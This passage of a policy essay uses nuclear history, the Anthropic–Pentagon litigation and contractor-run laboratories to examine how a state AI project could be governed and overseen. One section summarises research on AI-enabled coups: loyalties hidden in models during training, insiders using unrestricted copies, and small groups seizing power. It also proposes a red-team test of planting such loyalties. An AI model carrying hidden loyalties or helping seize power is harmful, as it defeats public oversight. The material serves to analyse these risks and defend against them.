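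By February 1944 the project's spending was too large to hide from everyone. Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three leaders of the House what the money was for, and four senators heard the same in June. The legislators agreed to get the funds through without explaining their purpose to colleagues. In May 1945 five members of the House committee that approved spending visited the plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. By then the project was close to its first test and had spent most of its roughly $2 billion.

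Congress as a whole thus paid for the bomb without debating it. The wartime leaders had reasons for this, and the seven legislators who knew did not object. But nobody had asked those seven to judge whether Groves was running the project well, and they could not have done so after promising silence.

### The fight over the peacetime law

The War Department had a bill ready when the war ended. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. May chaired the House Military Affairs Committee and tried to end its hearings on the bill after one day.

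The May-Johnson bill would have created a commission of nine part-time members, with a full-time administrator to run the work. Serving military officers could have held any of these posts. The commissioners could have controlled research through licences and severely punished breaches of secrecy, and the president would have had little power to remove them.

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were alarmed by the bill. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and others feared that a general would become administrator, that part-time commissioners would not restrain him, and that the compartmentalization they had tolerated during the war would become permanent. They also thought the secrecy rules could extend to ordinary university physics. But Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence at first supported the bill, partly because they wanted a law soon. The opponents formed associations, went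 to Washington and forced May to hold another day of hearings. Their associations grew into the Federation of American Scientists, the think tank that now proposes a national AI laboratory.

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill in December. It called for five full-time civilian commissioners whom the president could dismiss at any time, gave the government a monopoly on fissile material, and promised free exchange of basic scientific information. It gave the armed forces no formal role. Truman, who had come to doubt the War Department's bill, publicly backed civilian control in early 1946.

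The military side then gained ground in February 1946, when the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review any commission action it thought relevant to national defence. Thousands of people wrote to Congress in protest, and Vandenberg accepted a narrower version. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

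| | May-Johnson bill | McMahon bill as introduced | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leadership** | Nine part-time commissioners and an administrator | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners and a general manager |
| **Serving officers** | Could be commissioners or administrator | No place on the commission | No place on the commission, but an officer headed its weapons division |
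| **Dismissal of commissioners** | President had little power | President could dismiss them at will | President could dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct |
| **Secrecy** | Broad controls and severe penalties | Free exchange of basic science | Atomic information secret unless released, with death as the maximum penalty for betraying it |
| **Special oversight by Congress** | None | None | An 18-member joint committee |

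The Act let the armed forces challenge the commission through the Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult this committee on everything the committee considered relevant to military uses of atomic energy. If the committee thought the commission was harming defence, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy. If a secretary agreed, he could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. The commission also had to get the president's approval at least once a year to produce bombs, and he could order it to hand them over to the armed forces.

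Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", an unusually strong duty for an agency with so many secrets.

The scientists got civilian commissioners but did not get the openness they wanted. The Act made information about atomic weapons and reactors secret from the moment anyone created it, unless the commission decided otherwise, and its penalties were as harsh as those they had opposed in the War Department's bill. Putting civilians in charge of an AI project would not make its research public either, unless the law dealt with publication separately.

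The division of labour would also be harder to copy. The commission could argue that a medical isotope was outside the Military Liaison Committee's remit. Almost everything about a frontier model has some military use, so a committee that could decide what was relevant would review the whole project. An AI law would need to specify which decisions the armed forces had a right to be consulted on, such as releasing a model with a new ability to attack computer networks.

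### Who held the bombs

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's plants and its few bombs at the start of 1947. The armed forces soon asked for the bombs back, arguing that they could not rely on a weapon that another agency would have to hand over in a crisis. Truman refused in July 1948 because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

President Truman gradually changed his mind about civilian custody of nuclear weapons after the Korean War began. In 1950 he let the Air Force keep bombs overseas without their nuclear cores. In April 1951 he transferred nine cores to the military, and in 1952 he agreed that it should hold the weapons kept abroad and some of those at home. President Eisenhower transferred many more. By the early 1960s the armed forces held the great majority of the stockpile, and in 1967 President Johnson gave them custody of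 the remaining finished weapons.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended without Congress repealing the 1946 settlement, which had let the president move weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought defence required it. Changes in bomb design also helped to end it. Early bombs had removable cores that civilians could store separately. Designers later sealed the core inside the weapon, which made it quicker to use but left civilian custodians with no separate part to withhold.

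Civilian agencies have controlled the design and production of American nuclear warheads for about 80 years, but they had exclusive custody of the weapons for only about four. They kept the role that did not slow the armed forces down in a crisis. This suggests that a civilian AI agency might keep the job of training models but lose its say over their use soon after the first serious war scare. Congress could make it harder to transfer that control by requiring its own approval, instead of leaving the decision to the president.

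Coded locks were a more durable barrier. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee visited bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with very little to stop a pilot from taking off with one. They pressed for a technical fix, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. A locked bomb could sit on a military base but could not be used without a code from higher up. An AI project could similarly split the key to a model's weights between two agencies, but this would no longer help once someone had an unlocked copy.

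### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the first public dispute over military use of a frontier model, a private company tried to keep limits on how the armed forces could use its product, and civilians appointed by the president tried to remove those limits. No civilian commission was involved.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company held a top-secret clearance and, from July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but had always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

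In autumn 2025 the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War by the administration) asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

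Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to that. After an early court victory, acting attorney general Todd Blanche made the constitutional argument that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

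How much the word "lawful" restrains the Pentagon depends on what Congress has passed, and Congress has passed little on military AI. It has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The main rule on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, is the department's own directive. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. The secretary can change the directive but must tell Congress within 30 days. Congress also requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. In April the service wrote that nobody outside the department knew of any frontier model in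 such a weapon, so the Pentagon and Anthropic may have been fighting about a future use.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

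Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, both meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government systems. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It sued in California over one designation and in Washington, D.C., over the other.

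The two courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority by ordering contractors to boycott the company. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see, change or switch off what it was doing, so it had no technical way to enforce the written limits on use. Lin did not accept every claim, and stressed that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

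In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the needs of an active war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer then argued the Pentagon could have taken the milder step of no longer buying from the company, while the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had to act quickly.

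On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lawfare describes this as a fear that undisclosed guardrails would carry out a company's private view of morality. Lin had looked for evidence that Anthropic would do this and found none. The majority was more willing than Lin to let the secretary judge the risk.

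For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar it from defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider boycott still stands. Officials expected to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the petition and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court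 has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

### If the state had owned the model

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. If the government had owned Claude, there would have been no contract to renegotiate, and officials could have retrained the model to remove any tendency to refuse requests. They would also have had less reason to fear a supplier poisoning an update, though they would still have had to trust the government's own engineers or its contractor's.

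Anyone who objected would have had a much weaker legal position. Anthropic won in California as a private speaker, but public employees have less protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not cover what they say as part of their official duties. A laboratory director who refused to prepare a model for domestic surveillance could lose the job and have little to argue in court. If a whole civilian agency refused, the president could simply order it to comply, as the 1946 Act allowed presidents to do with bombs.

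The public might also never have heard about the dispute if it had been between two government agencies, because officials would have argued in classified memos. The emails between Amodei and Michael came out because Anthropic had the money and lawyers to sue. In one from 4 March, a day after the Pentagon had formally declared Anthropic a threat, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

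Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" still deserves an answer. Nobody voted for Amodei, and a company can drop its limits as freely as it adopts them. Anthropic's refusal also did little to stop the Pentagon, which had other suppliers. A law would bind every supplier, and a state project as well. Congress could ban particular uses of AI by any federal agency, or allow them only with a court's permission, so neither a company nor an official would have to decide alone what was acceptable. Such a law matters more under state ownership, because there would no longer be a company contract that also limited how the government used AI.

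### Oversight of a secret project

Someone must also be able to find out when officials break a law. Congress, the courts, inspectors general and the press all help do this, but secrecy weakens each in a different way.

Secrecy can exclude most members of Congress from oversight. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may inform only eight members: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The Pentagon has a similar option for its most secret programmes. Members who are briefed usually cannot consult their own experts. After a 2003 briefing on secret domestic surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without help. He could do little more than keep a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope. A senator briefed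 on a frontier training run would have the same difficulty, with harder technical material.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a better model, because it had cleared staff, a legal right to information and power over the commission's legislation. But its members became some of the strongest promoters of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A committee on AI could keep the access and the expert staff, while a separate committee with less reason to favor the project controlled the budget.

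Courts need someone to bring a case, and people who cannot prove that a secret programme affected them usually cannot sue. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance for this reason in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Even a plaintiff with an obvious injury may not get the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it as a military secret. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

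Inspectors general work inside the departments and can see classified files, so secrecy hampers them least. But they depend on the people they investigate. The defence secretary can cite national security to block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general, though he must then explain himself to Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice, but did not reinstate them.

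During the Second World War, American editors agreed to a government request not to write about atomic research. In peacetime, a secret project would have to rely more on clearances and the threat of prison. These deter spies, but they also deter honest staff from talking to journalists, who rely on such sources.

These weaknesses reinforce each other. Just over three months after the decision in *Clapper*, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed another programme, which collected records of Americans' telephone calls, and people could now show that it affected them. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it in that form soon afterwards. The courts and most of Congress had learned that there was something to examine only through press reports that depended on someone committing a crime.

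Overseers of an AI project could rely on usage records instead of leaks, because every use of a model passes through computers that can record it. The law could require the project to keep a log that its managers cannot edit and to send a copy to inspectors outside the department. The log would be as sensitive as the project, but a few technical staff with security clearances could read it without revealing anything to the public.

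### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar worried in 2024 about concentrating power in a single Western project. They took the argument further with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which starts from the fact that seizing a country has always taken the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and some may refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

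If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each person whose help a plot requires has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. With five, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real people influence each other, so the first figure is too high, but a plot that needs fewer people would still be less likely to be exposed.

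Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. An organisation's leaders could openly deploy systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could hide a loyalty in a model during training, so that it behaved normally until that person needed it, even after other organisations had adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The group might be officers, the heads of an AI company, or a head of state who wants to escape the limits on the office.

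A central state project would make the last of these dangers worse almost by definition, because it would put the best systems in one place. But the argument depends on a large gap between the project and everyone else, and on AI controlling enough of what governments do by force. If companies or allied governments had models nearly as good, they could detect a plot and resist it. A plot also requires someone or something to seize places such as television stations, and until machines can do that, soldiers will keep some power to refuse.

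They recommend that developers and governments agree that AI systems must not help anyone seize power illegally, and write this into the rules models follow, into contracts and into law. Military systems should obey the law instead of a particular person. Outside auditors should examine models and their training for hidden loyalties. Security has to stop insiders, including the most senior, from secretly altering a model or using an unrestricted copy. Several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems, so that no single office has a monopoly on them.

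These measures conflict with some of the others in this debate. Giving more bodies access creates more places where the weights could be stolen. A model that refuses unlawful orders also has built-in guardrails, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. To set these guardrails apart, Congress would have to approve them and the military would have to test them. Even then, "obey the law" is a hard instruction to give a machine. Two federal courts reached opposite results on closely related actions against Anthropic within a month, and a model would have had to decide what the law required before either court had ruled.

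Civilian status is not on the list of safeguards, and there is little historical reason to add it. In the 1970s, a Senate investigation found that the FBI and the CIA, both civilian agencies, had spied on Americans because of their politics. The Army and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had done the same. In Peru, the elected president, Alberto Fujimori, dissolved Congress in 1992 with the army's support. These cases suggest that civilians with secret powers abuse them too. They cannot show whether soldiers would have done so more often, because the agencies also differed in their missions and opportunities.

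An experiment could separate the effect of civilian control from the effect of logs and audits. At both civilian and military sites that already use AI on classified networks, an independent team would play a director who tries to obtain an unrestricted copy of a model or plant a hidden loyalty in one. Half the trials at each kind of site would run with independent logs and outside audits, and half without. If civilian sites caught many more attempts even without those safeguards, that would suggest civilian control offers some protection of its own. If detection rose and fell with the safeguards at both kinds of site, Congress should worry less about which department gets the project and more about writing logs and audits into its charter. The staff would have to be unaware of the exercise, and no exercise can reproduce how people would respond to a real order from the president.

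## What contractor-run nuclear sites show about accountability

Logs and audits help only if someone acts on them. Auditors and investigators have examined the US nuclear weapons laboratories for decades, so there is a long record of what happened after they found problems. This record also tests the main promise of the GOCO model, that a contractor can be free to manage a laboratory and still answer to the state.

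Los Alamos is the most useful case because officials have tried many remedies there. Since 1999, Congress has created a new agency to supervise the laboratory, and that agency has changed the operator twice, raised the maximum fee about ninefold and, in one year, withheld 90% of it.

### The spy scandal and the new agency

In early 1999, press reports alleged that China had stolen the design of the W88, an advanced American warhead, from Los Alamos. In May a House committee reported that China had taken classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to China, and after nine months in jail he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data.

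Former senator Warren Rudman led a review of the laboratories' security for President Clinton. The Rudman report (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999) praised the science but concluded that the Energy Department had "the worst security record on secrecy" that the panel's members had ever encountered.

The board could not establish how much damage spies had done, but it was much surer about why security had stayed weak. Investigators had been finding the same faults for more than 25 years. Officials and laboratory managers had learned to outlast anyone who tried to correct them, which was easy because the department had nine secretaries in 22 years. They even disputed and delayed a security directive that Clinton issued in February 1998. So many layers of officials shared responsibility for the laboratories that nobody had enough authority to fix the problems.

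State ownership therefore did not guarantee that the laboratories would follow the president's orders. A state-backed AI project could likewise fail to follow an order to lock down a frontier model's weights, and a thief could copy them long before officials settled the dispute.

Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work on 1 March 2000. The semi-autonomous agency stayed inside the Energy Department, but its staff answered to the energy secretary and not to the department's other officials. This was supposed to shorten the chain of command. But the secretary at the time, Bill Richardson, gave several department officials second jobs in the NNSA, which blurred the separation from the start. The department also kept its own offices for matters such as safety and security, so the laboratories still had to satisfy both the department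 and the NNSA.

### The shutdown of 2004

On 16 July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, who worked for the University of California, stopped almost all work at the laboratory. A laser had partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection, and two classified computer disks appeared to be missing. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. Investigators later found that the disks had never existed. Staff had created inventory numbers for them by mistake and falsified records to hide the error.

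Laboratory managers and NNSA officials divided the work into 384 activities and rated the risk of each. They classed 341 as low risk, and almost all of these resumed within about a month. Most of the 25 moderately hazardous activities restarted between late August and November. The 18 most hazardous activities included work with nuclear materials, and most restarted between October 2004 and February 2005. A few critical activities, such as explosive tests for weapons programmes, continued under special supervision, in some cases until May. The reviews found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, and the laboratory had to fix 430 of them before the affected work could restart.

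This is some of the best evidence for the GOCO model. The contractor's own director stopped work at the laboratory, and the federal officials on site agreed with the decision and approved each restart of the more hazardous work. It also helped that the government kept reimbursing the laboratory's costs, so stopping did not threaten the university with ruin. An AI company that had put its own money into a training run would have much more to lose. The delay did limited damage. Managers said almost all the programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, although some weapons scientists had less time to analyse their tests.

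The shutdown is weaker evidence that the government could hold the contractor to account, because nobody knew what it had cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million and NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. The laboratory had not recorded how much time staff spent on the shutdown, so both sides had to use formulas. GAO illustrates the difference with an invented unit that pays its staff $10,000 a day and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work:

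| Work still suspended | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Moderate and high risk | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| High risk only | $1,000 | $10,000 |

NNSA's method overstated the cost because it counted the whole unit as idle until its last activity had resumed, while the laboratory's method understated it by leaving out many support costs. NNSA proposed to refuse payment for only $14.3 million, or between 4% and 12% of the total, depending on which estimate is used. GAO thought it reasonable to pay the rest because the contract allowed the laboratory to stop work for safety. A government that wants contractors to stop dangerous work probably has to accept paying for stoppages, but this means that taxpayers also pay when a contractor's poor management makes stopping necessary.

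The shutdown did not quickly change how people worked. GAO found that staff had not followed procedures in at least three serious incidents after the shutdown began. One employee who inhaled acid fumes and went to hospital did not report the accident to managers for seven weeks. Laboratory officials told GAO that employees knew the rules but had long regarded them as an unnecessary burden.

### Paying the operator more

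The Energy Department decided to end the University of California's monopoly on running Los Alamos after a series of financial and security failures. It opened the contract to competition and raised the maximum annual fee to $79 million, about nine times the previous amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power and Money in Los Alamos Contract*. Officials hoped a company with more to gain would manage the laboratory better.

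Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit company, won the contract and took over in June 2006. Its owners were the engineering firm Bechtel, two other companies and the University of California. The university had received a fixed fee of $5.8 million for its last eight months running the laboratory alone, according to NNSA's *FY2006 Appraisal of The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The new company earned $58 million in its first full fiscal year, according to *New LANL Contractor Earns $58 Million Fee* (Wong 2008). About $22 million of this was fixed, and the other $36 million was roughly 70% of the maximum performance fee.

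The new operator soon had trouble too. In October 2006 police searching a trailer for drugs found classified documents that a subcontractor's employee had taken from the laboratory. The Energy Department proposed fines of about $3 million for the university, which had been in charge during most of the underlying failures, and $300,000 for the new company. The energy secretary also dismissed the head of NNSA, one of the few times in this history that a senior official lost a job over the laboratory's security.

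Larger fees did not solve the problem of what to reward. In 2008 GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* found that the annual performance plans gave the operator too little reason to make lasting improvements in security. The operator's own system for finding and reporting problems, which federal officials were supposed to be able to rely on, was also incomplete. An AI laboratory with a yearly fee would have the same difficulty, because a company could earn most of the money by meeting this year's targets while putting off expensive work to protect next year's models.

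In 2009, the companies running Los Alamos and Livermore stopped releasing their long performance evaluations, citing commercial confidentiality, according to APS's *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*. Taxpayers were paying these companies partly for good performance, but for several years could not read the official assessments of it. NNSA has since resumed publishing evaluations.

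### The waste drum

On 14 February 2014, a drum of plutonium-contaminated waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers at the laboratory had packed the waste with a wheat-based cat litter, which reacted with the nitrate salts in the drum. Government investigators blamed the laboratory's operator for failing to catch the change in materials, and federal officials for supervising the operator poorly.

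NNSA called this a first-degree performance failure. It paid the operator $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million for the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). It also refused to extend the contract by a year and withdrew an extension the company had already earned, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* reported.

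This punishment was severe for such a contract but small compared with the damage. The repository closed for nearly three years. The federal government agreed to a $74 million settlement with New Mexico, and the total bill could reach $2 billion, according to an estimate in WISE International's *WIPP waste fiasco could cost US$2 billion*. The $57 million lost fee would be less than 3% of that. A new ventilation system alone would cost roughly $486 million, The Hill reported. More than ten years after the accident, the repository was still receiving waste more slowly than before, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP shipment rates gradually rebounding, GAO finds*.

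The government itself added to the delay. The Energy Department's plan for reopening the repository left no spare time for known risks, and the restart ran almost nine months late and $64 million over the estimate, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Faults Energy Department on WIPP Restart Process* (2016). Officials, unlike contractors, have no fee to lose for a mistake like this, so Congress has to find another way to hold them responsible.

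A comparison with Livermore weakens the case for blaming the accident on the profit motive. The four organisations that owned Los Alamos's operator also owned Livermore's, together with the non-profit Battelle, and many of the same people sat on both boards. Yet in the year NNSA penalised Los Alamos, it praised Livermore's managers for turning their laboratory around (Jacobson, 2015, *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014*). The laboratories' contracts were also similar, so something else must explain much of the difference. Local managers, habits and the work itself are all plausible explanations.

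Losing the contract cost the owners more than losing the fee. The contract could have run for 20 years, until 2026, but NNSA ended it in 2018. If the maximum fee had stayed at its 2014 level, the owners could have earned up to about $500 million in the remaining eight years. The threat of losing future work may therefore influence an operator more than any annual fee deduction, provided the operator expects to stay and believes the government could replace it.

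The next operator, Triad National Security, took over in November 2018. Its owners are Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. The University of California has helped run Los Alamos through the 2004 shutdown, the 2014 accident and both changes of contract, and its experience may make it hard to replace. Incidents continued under Triad, and NNSA later cited it for nuclear safety violations in 2021 and withheld about $1.4 million of its fee.

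### Three reviews and a break-in

While Los Alamos was changing operators, three review groups studied the relationship between the laboratories and the government. All three thought officials put too much effort into the wrong kind of supervision.

Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led a panel that Congress appointed to study NNSA. It found a "dysfunctional system" after "decades of neglect", according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE* (2014). In 2015, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories reported on the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. It counted more than 50 earlier studies over four decades, many with similar conclusions. A National Academies panel then spent over four years tracking NNSA's response to the problems.

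| Review | What it found | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Augustine and Mies, 2014 | Separating NNSA from the rest of the department had failed, and officials and contractors no longer trusted each other | Bring NNSA back under the energy secretary, appoint its head for at least six years, and replace performance fees with fixed fees and longer contracts for good work |
| Laboratories commission, 2015 | Officials told laboratories how to do their work as well as what to achieve | Let laboratories choose their methods, make them report problems promptly, and pay fixed fees |
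| National Academies panel, 2016–2020 | Relations had improved, but NNSA could not show clearly whether its reforms worked | Put one senior official in charge of reform, measure its effects and give the head of NNSA a fixed term |

Critics, including three think tanks in 2013, have repeatedly complained that the sponsor stopped setting aims and started checking transactions. Over time, officials added approvals for individual purchases, plans and procedures. Managers then spent their time satisfying inspectors, and could blame the inspectors' rules when something went wrong. It was also harder to hold the contractor responsible for the outcome if an official had approved every step.

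In 1999 the Rudman report blamed the department's bureaucracy, and Congress tried to protect the weapons programme from it. Fifteen years later, Augustine's panel concluded that an agency half inside a department had neither real independence nor the secretary's full attention. Augustine told Congress that the structure "has not established the effective operational system that Congress intended", ExchangeMonitor reported. His panel's remedy would have undone much of the earlier reform.

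The 2012 break-in at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium, is a strong example for opponents of lighter supervision. Before dawn on 28 July, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences, painted slogans on the storage building and waited to be arrested. Investigators found that some cameras were broken and that guards had become used to false alarms. One company maintained the cameras and another employed the guards.

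Federal officials at the site had known that repairs were overdue, but some believed they should not intervene. Two years earlier, the department had begun giving contractors more freedom over how they met safety and security requirements, and officials described their new role as "eyes on, hands off". The Rudman report had described fences and guards as one of the laboratories' stronger points, so even a well-regarded part of the system could decay while officials knew about the problem.

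Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, accused the Augustine-Mies panel of condoning weaker oversight of failing contractors. The break-in and the waste drum make this a serious objection, because a laboratory that asks for freedom after such failures is asking officials to trust the people who allowed them.

Approving more paperwork would probably not have protected Y-12. An official could have signed every purchase order without noticing a broken camera that a test of the fence at night would have revealed immediately. For a frontier AI laboratory, this suggests that the sponsor should spend less time approving budgets and more time trying to steal the weights, using a team that reports to someone outside the laboratory. The sponsor should also have clear authority to order repairs when the team succeeds.

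The reviewers' preference for fixed fees is harder to assess. A fixed fee would stop operators from chasing annual scores, but it would have removed NNSA's quickest way to punish Los Alamos in 2014. An AI contract could pay a fixed fee in normal years and still let the sponsor cancel the fee or end the contract after a serious failure.

A fixed term for the head of the oversight agency would suit an AI project especially well, because managers at the nuclear laboratories so often outlasted reformers. The final National Academies report made 16 proposals and pointed to the earlier idea of a fixed term for the head of NNSA, according to ExchangeMonitor. A long term would help an official see a reform through, but would also make a bad official harder to remove.

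### Britain takes back two sites

Britain tried contractors at its most hazardous nuclear sites and later put the state back in charge. Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, stores waste from the country's first nuclear weapons and power stations. From 2008 a consortium of three companies, Nuclear Management Partners, ran it for the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body. In January 2015 the government announced it would end the contract, and in April 2016 the authority took over the company that runs the site.

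Ministers said Sellafield was too complex and uncertain for a private consortium to take responsibility for the whole site. Nobody knew exactly what was in some of the old storage ponds, so no contract could fix the price or date of cleaning them up. Auditors and members of Parliament had also criticised the consortium for delays and rising costs. The ministers' reasoning could also apply to frontier AI, because a contract cannot fix the price of making a system safe if researchers don't yet know how to do it.

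Performance has since been mixed. In 2018 Britain's National Audit Office found that the authority had reduced delays and overspending on Sellafield's major projects, though they were still likely to cost £913 million more than originally budgeted. In 2024 the audit office reported that cleaning up the site would take until 2125 and cost an estimated £136 billion, up almost 19% since 2019, and that the work was not yet good value for money. Public ownership also did not prevent cybersecurity failures, the kind of failure that would matter most to an AI project. In 2024 a court fined the state-owned company £332,500 for such failures between 2019 and 2023.

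Private contractors managed the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds British warheads, from 1993. The last was a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco. The Ministry of Defence took direct ownership in July 2021, and said this would simplify its relationship with the establishment, make the nuclear programme more agile and give taxpayers better value.

The year before the takeover, the National Audit Office reported that a new building for assembling warheads would cost £1.8 billion, more than twice the original budget, and open about six years late. The auditors also blamed the ministry, which had let construction begin before the design was ready, under a contract that left the government with the financial risk. The building was still unfinished after the takeover. Much of the establishment's other work is secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether state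 ownership has improved it.

Neither case shows that the state runs nuclear sites better than contractors do. Britain has no site similar to Sellafield that kept its private managers, so there is nothing to compare it with. Removing the consortium eliminated a layer of management and its fee, and ministers could no longer blame a contractor, but the old waste was just as difficult to handle.

### What happened when reactors were sold for profit

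Better evidence on the effects of profit comes from American nuclear power stations, because some changed owners while others did not. In the late 1990s, states began to deregulate their electricity markets, and about half of the country's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. Many people expected the new owners to cut corners.

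In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) found that safety improved at nuclear reactors after they were sold. Her method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incidents fell from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others. She would attribute a fall of two a year to the sales, because the other two would probably have happened anyway. She also adjusted for differences in the reactors' size and technology.

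The study measured safety by unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and the amount of radiation workers received. All of these fell at the reactors with new owners, although serious incidents are rare enough to make the estimates imprecise. The reactors also produced more electricity (an earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found a rise of about 10 percentage points), so the safety improvements did not come from running the plants less.

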